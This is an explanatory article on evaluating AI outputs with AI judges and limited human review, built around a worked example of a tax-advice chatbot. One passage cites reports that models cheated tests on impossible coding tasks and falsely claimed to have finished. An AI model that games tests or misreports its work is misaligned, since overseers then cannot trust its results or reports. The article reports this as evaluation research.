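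Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53, which is too wide to identify a winner. Prediction-powered inference found the right winner but overestimated its lead. No method did well here, because the judges were little better than chance on Gemma 3's responses.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not on mathematics questions, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The true gap between the two models was 0.3 points, yet shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both estimates excluded zero. The check also needs human labels for both models' answers, so sharing a calibration saves less labeling.

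Shared calibration can work when the judge's behaviour is stable. According to AICET's project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the regression that corrected the judges of feedback on students' Python programs needed human labels on only five models' feedback. But all the models were commenting on the same programs. A company that replaces its chatbot has less reason to expect such stability, and would be safer labelling a random sample of the new chatbot's answers.

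### A judge that nobody has to trust

In the regress argument, an evaluator deserves trust only after someone has validated it. Prediction-powered inference gives a sound estimate of the average even if nobody has validated the judge. The judge can be biased in unknown ways, as long as people label a random sample of the items it judged. A bad judge makes the confidence interval wider or contributes nothing, but it does not bias the estimate.

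*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method under bad conditions. In one simulation, every judge was biased in the same direction. In another, all the judges failed together on about 8 percent of the items, which no panel can detect by voting. The method's error guarantees held in both cases because they depend on random human audits. More accurate judges reduced the number of labels required, but the guarantees didn't depend on them.

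*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes treating AI ratings in general this way. The evaluation is meant to estimate the human ratings, and the AI ratings are cheap extra data that help estimate them. This keeps the evaluation chain very short, because the estimate doesn't rely on the judge being right. If someone doubts the judge, the company does not need a second judge to check it, though a second judge might still be worth adding if it raised the correlation with the human labels.

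Suppose again that a tax allowance has changed and every AI judge still applies the old one. Advisers who know the new rule will fail some of the randomly sampled answers that the judges passed, and the corrected score will fall. But if the advisers have missed the change too, the correction will reproduce their mistake. If they wrongly pass 4 percent of the answers and make no other errors, the estimate will be about 4 points too high, however many answers they label. Lee and colleagues assume that the human labels are correct, and the other methods here also estimate how the labellers would mark the full set. Collecting more AI verdicts cannot establish whether the labellers are right.

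The correction also applies only to the average. When the tax company learns that 77 percent of its answers are correct, it still does not know which ones. About 690 of the 8,000 answers that its judge passed are wrong, and clients would receive all of them if the judge decided which answers to send. The human-labeled sample can also miss rare failures entirely. If one answer in 1,000 would expose a client to a serious penalty, the month's 10,000 answers include about ten of these, and a random sample of 400 has a two-in-three chance of containing none of them.

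## Deciding what scarce experts should look at

The tax company's 400 random labels worked well for estimating an average, but more than 2,200 wrong answers went unread. Estimating an average, correcting individual verdicts and looking for rare disasters are different tasks, and a sample that suits one can be nearly useless for another.

Suppose that the next month the judge gives each of 10,000 answers a score between 0 and 1. It passes the answers with high or middling scores and fails the rest. The company doesn't know the last two columns of this table, but they determine where an adviser's time does the most good:

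| Score band | Share of answers | Judge's verdict | Answers the advisers would pass | Judge's verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | Pass | 95% | 5% |
| Middle | 20% | Pass | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 10% | Fail | 20% | 20% |

The advisers have time for 200 reviews. If the company only wants to correct verdicts, it should use them all on the middle band, where the advisers would overturn about 80 verdicts. They would overturn about 27 if the reviews were spread evenly over the month's work. But the company would learn nothing about the other 8,000 answers by reviewing only the middle band, so it could not estimate its average from those reviews.

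### Sampling within score bands

For an average, the company can divide the 200 labels between the bands in proportion to their size, which means 140, 40 and 20, and choose at random within each band. It then weights each band's pass rate by the band's share of all answers. If the sample matches the table, the estimate is

**0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.805**

This is stratified sampling. A simple random sample of 200 would have a variance of 0.805 × 0.195 / 200, or about 0.00078. With bands, only the variation inside each band counts:

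**(0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.80) / 200 ≈ 0.00049**

The variance is 38 percent lower. The 95 percent margin of error shrinks from 5.5 points to 4.3, as if the company had bought 323 random labels instead of 200. The gain comes from removing the risk that the sample contains too many answers from the low band, as a simple random sample can happen to do.

The judge's scores are used only to sort the answers into bands, so a bad judge cannot bias the estimate. If the scores were meaningless, every band would have about the same pass rate, and the company's estimate would be about as precise as one from a simple random sample. The bands account for 38 percent of the variation in the advisers' verdicts. This share corresponds to ρ² in the correction methods, so the same limit applies to what a weak judge can save.

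Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much further a team can get. They took four collections of items that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels and let each method reveal a quarter of them. Three collections recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The fourth held 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, labelled for whether the cited evidence supported them.

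Most of the reduction in squared error came from using ten score bands with proportional labels. Without them, the error was 7 to 62 percent higher on the preference data, and almost three times as high for one of the 19 systems. Correcting the banded estimate with the judge's scores then added little. Even the best possible linear correction, which Liu and colleagues calculated using labels a real team would not have, reduced the squared error by only a further 1.00 to 5.27 percent. With a single band, correction reduced the error by 5 to 38 percent on the preference data. Bands and corrections seem to use the same information, so a team that uses one gains less from adding the other.

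### Giving some bands more labels than others

In theory, each band should get labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the human verdicts in it. For the tax company that means 105 labels for the high band, 67 for the middle and 28 for the low, which lowers the variance by another 13 percent. But this calculation requires the pass rates, which the company is trying to estimate.

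The judge's own confidence is a risky substitute. A company that believed the high band was almost all correct might give it 20 labels, the middle band 120, and the low band 60. The variance would then be 62 percent higher than for a simple random sample, because 20 labels would have to represent 7,000 answers.

When Liu and colleagues let the automatic scores set the quotas, the squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems compared with proportional sampling. In the best case it fell by 49.5 percent, but in the worst case it rose by 71.7 percent. In that worst case, the scores in the top band were all close to 1, so the rule cut the band's quota from 25 labels to five, but people had accepted only 77 percent of the answers in that band.

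A team can also collect some of its labels in a pilot and use the results to decide where the rest go. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the labels for the pilot. The quotas they learned from it did worse than quotas based on scores alone for all 19 systems. Averaging the two sets of quotas beat using scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but with preference data it did better in only one of eight setups.

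The adaptive methods also produced misleading margins of error. Intervals that should have contained the true figure 95 percent of the time did so 88 to 94 percent of the time with the averaged quotas, and 75 to 91 percent with the purely learned ones. One reason is that the pilot's results affect how many more labels a band gets, and so how much those same results count in the band's average. The other is that a band with only a few labels often looks less varied than it is.

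Scoring each system more accurately did not guarantee a better choice between them. With 100 labels per system, the quotas based on scores picked the wrong winner in 14.2 percent of trials, compared with 10.1 percent for proportional quotas.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling in five to ten bands, or fewer when labels are scarce, and reporting the weighted average of the human labels. A team that has old labels from similar work can use them to test whether a more sophisticated method would have helped. The tax company has only one month of these labels, which is hardly enough to justify a pilot.

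### How many labels to buy

The formula for effective labels also works backwards. Suppose a company wants the precision of *n*\* random human labels, and the judge's scores explain a share *R*² of the variation in human verdicts on *N* judged items. The number of human labels it needs is

***n*\*(1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n*\*/*N*)**

In an example from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, the goal is to match the precision of 200 human ratings, and the AI ratings explain 70% of the variance in human ratings (*R*² = 0.70). With 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. Adding more AI ratings barely helps, because the number of human ratings can't fall below 200 × 0.30, or 60. When *R*² is only 0.1 and the goal is to match 100 human ratings, doubling the AI ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the number of human ratings needed from 95 to 92.

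The paper also considers judges that are better at some kinds of item than others. Shifting human ratings towards items the judge rates poorly reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.9 percent when the judge was very good on one kind (*R*² of 0.8) and very poor on the other (0.1). With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely 2 percent.

A small pilot may overestimate *R*², which would make the study too small. If the true value in the first example were 0.5, the 65 human ratings would be worth about 126 instead of 200. The paper recommends planning with a deliberately low value of *R*².

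Sometimes a team wants to know how closely a judge's scores track human scores, not how good the outputs are. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other AI models to choose which items people should label for this purpose. It draws 20 random subsets and calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models on each. People then label the subset on which this agreement is nearest to its value on the full collection.

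Across 15 sets of human ratings, the method reduced the average error by 18.7 percent compared with a random subset and needed 32.5 percent fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, it required 25 expert labels instead of 50, which saved $1,041.67 at five minutes a label and $500 an hour.

In a single trial, though, *Metric Match* beat a random subset only 53.8 percent of the time. A company that validates its judge once is therefore not much more likely to get a closer estimate than it would with a random subset, although it may avoid some of the larger errors. The method also assumes that when the models' agreement on a subset is typical, the judge's agreement with people on that subset is typical too. If the models share a blind spot, their agreement will not help the experts find it.

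### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

A company can correct individual verdicts by letting the AI judge decide the easy cases and sending the rest to experts. Companies usually sort the cases by the judge's confidence, but it is hard to choose how confident the judge must be for its verdict to stand without review.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold with human labels. They start with a very strict threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the items it would accept. They use this count to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop just before the bound exceeds the user's chosen limit.

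Suppose the company wants 90 percent confidence that the judge disagrees with people on no more than 10 percent of the items it accepts. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 labelled items and disagrees with people on 8. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 6 percent, so the company can try a lower threshold. There, the judge accepts 300 items and disagrees on 25. The observed rate is 8.3 percent, but the upper bound is about 11 percent, so the company goes back to the stricter threshold.

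When the target was 90 percent agreement on a set of summaries, this procedure met it in 90.8 percent of 1,000 runs and accepted 55.7 percent of the items. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9 met the target in only 42 percent of runs, because the model was overconfident. Jung and colleagues got a better measure of confidence by showing the model examples of several people's choices, having it imitate each person and checking how much the imitations agreed.

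The guarantee covers the accepted items as a group. A judge that agrees with people on 91 percent of them may still be right on only half of the questions about estates. The company would need enough labelled estate questions to set a separate threshold for them.

Accuracy alone does not determine how much of a system's work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

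An AI judge's uncertainty can come from its own lack of knowledge or from real disagreement among experts, and asking an expert helps only with the first. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separated the two on sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Sending experts the items where the judge's lack of knowledge seemed greatest removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the items where its total uncertainty was highest. A much simpler rule, sending the items with the fewest labels so far, removed 14.3.

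Lail also asked a judge to predict the rolls of loaded dice. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and less than 1 when the description merely mentioned that the die was weighted. Its predictions were about equally bad in both cases.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

Many pipelines escalate to a stronger AI model before they involve a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a cascade with JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the cascade kept JEV's verdict when JEV's confidence was high and passed the other 31 percent of pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41 percent as much. On two harder sets of questions, it had to escalate 74 percent of pairs to match GPT-6.

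A cascade of AI judges is a good way to save money, but a poor way to find the first judge's worst mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave other AI judges the items that JEV had got wrong with the most confidence. These judges repeated JEV's wrong answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. For the confident errors of Perplexity's Decider, another cheap judge, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the paper's cascades were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

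A human reviewer at the end of the cascade can't correct mistakes that never reach them. Depending on the test, JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 in 12 to 21 percent of its errors when comparing pairs of answers, and GPT-6's was that high in 25 to 41 percent of its errors. JEV's confidence was also less reliable when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step in which a judge with low confidence searches the web for evidence before requesting human review. This could correct a judge that relies on an outdated tax allowance, but the search happens only if the judge's confidence is low.

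The company therefore needs to keep reviewing a random share of the answers that its judge rates with high confidence. Suppose its advisers spend 160 of their 200 reviews on the middle band and 40 on random answers from the high band. In a normal month, they will find about two wrong answers among those 40. That is a tiny share of the 350 wrong answers in the band, but these reviews are meant to detect change. If a new allowance raised the error rate in the high band from 5 to 15 percent, the advisers would find more than two errors about 19 times out of 20.

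*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for payments in the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged all the errors the simulation assumed it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 27 met it by adding ordinary review. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. The counts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but ordinary review can find errors in cases the AI did not flag.

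The random reviews and the escalated ones need separate records. In the tax company's case, a plain average of all 200 reviews would put the share of correct answers in these two bands at 67 percent. Weighting the bands by size gives the right figure, 87 percent.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Now suppose the company has checked 300 random answers for advice that could bring a client a serious penalty, and has found none. If each answer has a probability *p* of containing such advice, the chance of 300 clean answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this luck a 5 percent event. For *n* clean checks,

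**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At three minutes an answer, it gives:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Adviser's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |

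The last row is three months of the chatbot's entire output. If exactly one check finds a failure, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need roughly 475 checks to keep the bound below 1 in 100.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same arithmetic to work out when people can stop checking an AI's drafts. In his model, checking pays as long as the error rate is above

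**time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)**

If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85 percent, and a team needs 352 clean drafts in a row before it can be confident that its error rate is lower. The high band's error rate of 5 percent is far above the threshold. In the model, guessing an error rate ten times too low wastes up to 33.5 minutes a task, while guessing ten times too high wastes about 7, so a team that is unsure should lean towards checking.

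Knowing where a failure could occur greatly reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose that only letters about estates can lead to the serious penalty, and that they make up 5 percent of the answers. Then checking 300 estate letters and finding no failures puts the failure rate below 1 percent of those letters, or 1 in 2,000 of all answers. A random sample of all answers would need 6,000 checks for the same bound. But if the same mistake can occur in letters about gifts, the bound covers only part of the risk. A few random checks of the other answers are the only protection against being wrong about where failures can occur.

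### What reviewers miss

The rule of three assumes that a reviewer notices every failure. If reviewers catch only a share *s*, then 3/*n* bounds the rate of failures that they would have noticed, and the bound on the true rate is

**3 / (*n* × *s*)**

If checking catches 60 percent of failures, 300 checks that find no failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.7 percent, and lowering that bound to 1 percent takes 500 such checks.

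Having one person read more answers takes fewer reviews than adding a second reviewer. Two people who each independently catch 60 percent of failures will together catch 84 percent, so 357 answers are enough for the 1 percent bound. But both people must read every answer, which makes 714 reviews, compared with 500 for one person. Double reviewing is more useful on a small sample, to show how much one reviewer misses.

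A catch rate of 60 percent may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted patient messages and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At a 25 percent catch rate, the 1 percent bound would need 1,200 checks.

Rarity probably makes matters worse. Research on vigilance has found that people who monitor for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as the session goes on, according to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Reading tax letters isn't the same as watching a screen, so the size of the effect may differ, but an adviser who has seen 400 harmless answers has good reason to expect another one. (Advisers may also lose the underlying skill over the years, which is a separate problem.)

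Reviewers may not notice that their checking has become superficial. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. They were often highly confident even when they missed it. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

A good track record could have a similar effect. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts it was checking had a tenth of their true error rate. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of drafts, up from none. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but a company may still want to be careful about telling its advisers that the chatbot is 99 percent accurate.

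### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can estimate *s* by slipping answers with known errors into the review queue and counting how many its advisers catch. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI judge that scored teaching videos. They changed some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale and showed the scores to 12 experienced teachers, who knew that the judge could be wrong but not that any scores had been changed. The teachers disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the scores that were about right. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point ones.

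The teachers did not always act on the errors they noticed. They had scored the videos themselves before seeing the judge's scores, and they revised their own scores in only 21 percent of the cases with a planted error. Dong and colleagues had altered more than a quarter of the scores the teachers saw, so the experiment cannot show how well people catch rare errors.

The same problem affects any company that plants errors. If it puts 50 bad answers among 500 real ones, its advisers will meet a planted error about every half hour and may become more alert than usual. Planting one in a hundred is more realistic, but collecting the results takes longer. If the advisers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 46 to 72 percent. If the true rate is 46 percent, establishing the 1 percent bound takes about 650 checks instead of 500.

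Planted errors must also resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A test with only wrong statements would have made the systems look better. Litvak does not know how closely the 100 errors match those in real papers. The tax company could copy the mistakes that clients have complained about, including omitted deadlines. It would have to remove every planted answer before a client saw it.

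### Dividing the hours

Evaluation teams publish the number of labels their experts gave more often than the number of hours the experts spent. In the German medical study described earlier, all ten physicians labelled the same 200 questions, producing 2,000 of the study's 9,200 labels, not counting any tie-breaking. More than a fifth of the labels therefore served mainly to measure how far the physicians agreed with each other.

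In a subset of 990 items, Li, Miao and colleagues had people review every published label that JEV or GPT-6 disputed. The reviewers did not know which judge had given which verdict. On 69 disputed items from a test of difficult questions, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. Reviewing disputes is an efficient way to settle which judge is better, but it leaves out the items on which both judges agreed with a wrong label.

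The timing of expert review can matter as much as the choice of items to review. *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?* (2026) compared checkpoints in AI-assisted reviews of evidence about health treatments. Experts who checked only the final output removed most of the serious risk but left smaller errors. When experts checked at the midpoint or after each stage, no serious errors remained. A tax adviser might also do more good by checking the facts a chatbot has taken from a client's letter than by reading its polished reply.

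Suppose the tax company can spare 30 hours of its advisers' time a month, which is 600 reviews. A reasonable division would be:

| Answers to review | Reviews | Hours | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from all bands, in proportion | 200 | 10 | An average to within 4.3 points, and 140 random checks of answers the judge was sure about |
| More of the middle band | 300 | 15 | About 120 corrected verdicts |
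| Random estate letters | 80 | 4 | If all are clean, a failure rate below about 4 percent of such letters, assuming the advisers miss nothing |
| Planted errors, mixed in with the rest | 20 | 1 | Over several months, an estimate of what the advisers do miss |

The bound for estate letters is weak after one month, but 240 clean checks over three months would lower it to just over 1 percent if the chatbot and the law stay the same. If the checks catch 60 percent of errors, the bound would be about 2 percent.

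In a busy month, the company should cut reviews from the middle band first. Some of the verdicts it leaves unreviewed will be wrong, but it can use the random sample to estimate what proportion. If it cuts the random sample instead, it won't be able to tell whether the answers its judge scores with high confidence have got worse.

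## Testing evaluators on tasks with checkable answers

The tax company can check some of its chatbot's answers without asking an adviser. If the chatbot tells a client how much tax she owes, a program can calculate the amount and compare it with the chatbot's answer. This is a checkable task, meaning that a test, a calculation, a proof or a later event can show whether the answer is correct without relying on an AI judge.

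The company can use tasks with checkable answers in two ways. It can replace the judge with the check, which ends the evaluation chain for those answers. Or it can have the judge mark the answers, compare its verdicts with the check's results, and use its accuracy as evidence about how well it marks letters that no program can check. The second use works only if accuracy on the checkable tasks carries over to the letters.

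### What people still decide

| Kind of task | The tax company's version | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Run the chatbot's spreadsheet formula on sample incomes | Which cases to try |
| Exact answer | Compare the tax due with a calculated figure | What the key says, and how much rounding to allow |
| Planted error | Change a deadline in a letter that an adviser has approved | What counts as an error, and how subtle to make it |
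| Forecast | Predict whether the tax office will allow a claim | How to word the question, and when to settle it |
| Measured outcome | Count the penalties that clients receive in the next year | Which outcome matters, and what else could have caused it |

**Unit tests** run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A function that returns 5 for every pair of numbers would pass the earlier test for the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20. Huyen gives a more thorough example from HumanEval, OpenAI's set of programming problems, in which a function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The seven test cases catch a function that always gives the same answer, because four should return "true" and three "false", but they don't include an empty list.

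**Exact answers** are the easiest to check, provided the answer key is right. They reveal little about the reasoning, since two mistakes in a tax calculation, for example, can cancel out and produce the correct total.

The difficulty of **planted errors** depends on the person planting them. Litvak began with a list of 62 kinds of error found in psychology papers, but AI models caught the first batch too easily. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would get full marks. Adding unaltered papers would help, although these may contain unknown errors of their own.

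*FLAWS* (2025) used AI models to insert 713 errors that undermined a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best model tested, identified only 39.1 percent of them, even with ten guesses for each. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI review systems on real mistakes and on contradictions that a model had written into papers. Every system did worse on the real mistakes, so the catch rate for planted errors may overstate how well a system catches real ones.

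**Forecasts** have answers that nobody can leak, because nobody knows them yet. But it is hard to choose an event that settles the right question. A tax office that examines few claims will allow most of them by default, so its acceptance of a claim is weak evidence that the claim was lawful. One outcome also can't show whether a forecast of 70 percent was good, so the company needs many forecasts and may wait a year or more for the results.

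Measured outcomes are often closest to what a company cares about, but they also depend on things other than the system being evaluated. Huyen gives the example of a system that recommends products. Sales may rise because of a promotion, so the company needs a randomised comparison to measure the system's effect. A whole task can also be easier to evaluate than one part of it. In chess, for example, it is much easier to see who won than to judge the strength of a single move.

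### Passing the test without doing good work

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared automated tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who look after the software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects that grades each fix by running tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models, covering 95 issues. The maintainers knew the fixes had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or a model had written them.

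The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were. If they approved 34 percent of a model's fixes, for example, its adjusted score was 50 percent. The adjusted rejection rate for AI fixes that had passed the tests was still about half. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the automated grader.

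Some of the rejected fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the original problem or broke other parts of the software. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt each and, unlike human developers, no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be a different size today.

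Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some tests require details that are not in the instructions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Human engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1 percent.

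The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks, even if the models passed every sound one.

A model may also deliberately pass a test without doing the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results from developers' own reports. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. These tasks were designed to invite cheating, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they show why a passing result is weaker evidence if the model can see or change the test.

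### When a check is a sound end point

A check can end the chain of evaluators when passing it is nearly the same as doing the job and the system under test cannot tamper with it. The tax calculation meets both conditions if the company has entered the client's facts correctly, because the law defines the amount, a separate program computes it, and the client wants that number. With formal proofs, passing the check is even closer to doing the job, though someone must confirm that the theorem means what they intended.

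The SWE-bench tests check only whether the code behaves correctly in the cases tried. Anyone who uses them to decide whether a fix is ready to adopt is also making a judgment about what the tests leave out. A team can find out how much that judgment matters by having people review a random sample of the outputs that passed. If the reviewers reject many of them, the team needs a better test or has to keep a human reviewer.

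More tasks may be checkable than first appears. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper. Grading the attempts only as successes or failures would have shown almost no progress until GPT-5, but grading them against a list of 14 requirements showed steady progress from GPT-3.5 onwards. The earliest attempts were so poor that a check would have had nothing to grade, which could have made the task look uncheckable. A person still had to decide that meeting the 14 requirements amounted to a correct reproduction.

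### Calibrating a judge

A judge is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence. Checkable tasks allow a team to test this without collecting a human label for every item:

1. Collect tasks that resemble the real work, and have someone rate their difficulty before the judge sees them.
2. Hide the answers. New questions are safest, because the judge may have seen old ones in training.
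3. Record each verdict and the judge's stated probability that it is right.
4. Group the verdicts by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its share correct.
5. Repeat the comparison for each level of difficulty.

Suppose the tax company does this with 400 of the chatbot's answers to calculation questions, and that the judge uses only three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions | Correct overall |
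|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 117 of 120 (98%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 177 of 200 (89%) |
| 80% | 54 of 60 (90%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 96 of 130 (74%) |
| 60% | 16 of 20 (80%) | 26 of 50 (52%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| **Average confidence** | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| **Share correct** | 93.5% | 64% | 79% |

The judge is 6.5 points too cautious on easy questions and 17 points too confident on hard ones. When all the questions are pooled, it seems only about 5 points too confident, and its 60 percent verdicts look perfectly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found the same pattern of underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones across current models.

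The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a judge's stated probabilities separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. On the hard questions, the company's judge scores 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50 percent every time.

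*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a team can't assume that one implies the other. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its actual chance of being right.

The company can now treat "95 percent" on a hard question as 75 percent and send more of those answers to an adviser. It should be slower to adjust the 60 percent group on easy questions, because with 16 correct out of 20, the true accuracy could be between about 58 and 92 percent.

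The correction may not hold for other kinds of work. *VERA* (2026) used a judge's internal activity to estimate which of its verdicts were right, then applied the method to five new judging tasks without any labels from them. Some of the signal carried over, but on the worst task it was little better than chance. Given one right and one wrong verdict picked at random, the estimate ranked the right one higher between 56.5 and 76 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

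### Whether accuracy carries over to fuzzy tasks

A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and competent people may disagree about the result. Some early research on whether evaluation skills transfer from one kind of task to another covered only fields with checkable answers. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, partly on bugs that people had inserted, and other researchers used graders trained on easy mathematics problems to help with harder ones. Neither result shows that such training helps a model judge fuzzy work, such as an essay or a legal argument.

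Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges by rewarding them for choosing the better of two answers. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was simply wrong. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, they had a model distort the request and answer the distorted version, and counted that answer as worse. They then tested the judges on pairs with a checkable right answer and on pairs that people had voted on:

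| Judge | Accuracy on checkable pairs | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after training | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 76.5% | 68.0% |

The larger judge improved by 7.2 points on checkable pairs and hardly at all on human votes, even though most of its training data came from chat. This may be because human votes are inconsistent, which limits how well any judge can predict them. Even the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68 percent on them. The smaller judge improved about equally on checkable pairs and human votes. Because the training mixed both kinds of task, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the mathematics.

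Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two, although they trained models to answer questions rather than to judge answers. They gave copies of one small model 5,000 training questions each. One copy trained on mathematics, and a program rewarded correct answers. Another trained on open-ended chat, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its replies. The last row shows a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects.

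| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Far more checkable questions | 77.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |

Mathematics training improved chat scores 45 percent as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71 percent as much on Arena-Hard. Adding far more checkable questions barely raised the chat scores further. AI judges graded the open-ended answers, so part of chat training's advantage could come from preferences that the reward model and the judges share. Length and formatting alone don't explain that advantage, since the gap on Arena-Hard remained after an adjustment for both.

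*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about judging. It contains 951 critiques of arguments in philosophy, AI safety and similar fields, each rated by experts. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This critique is mistaken because the premise is only about what she believes. Three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

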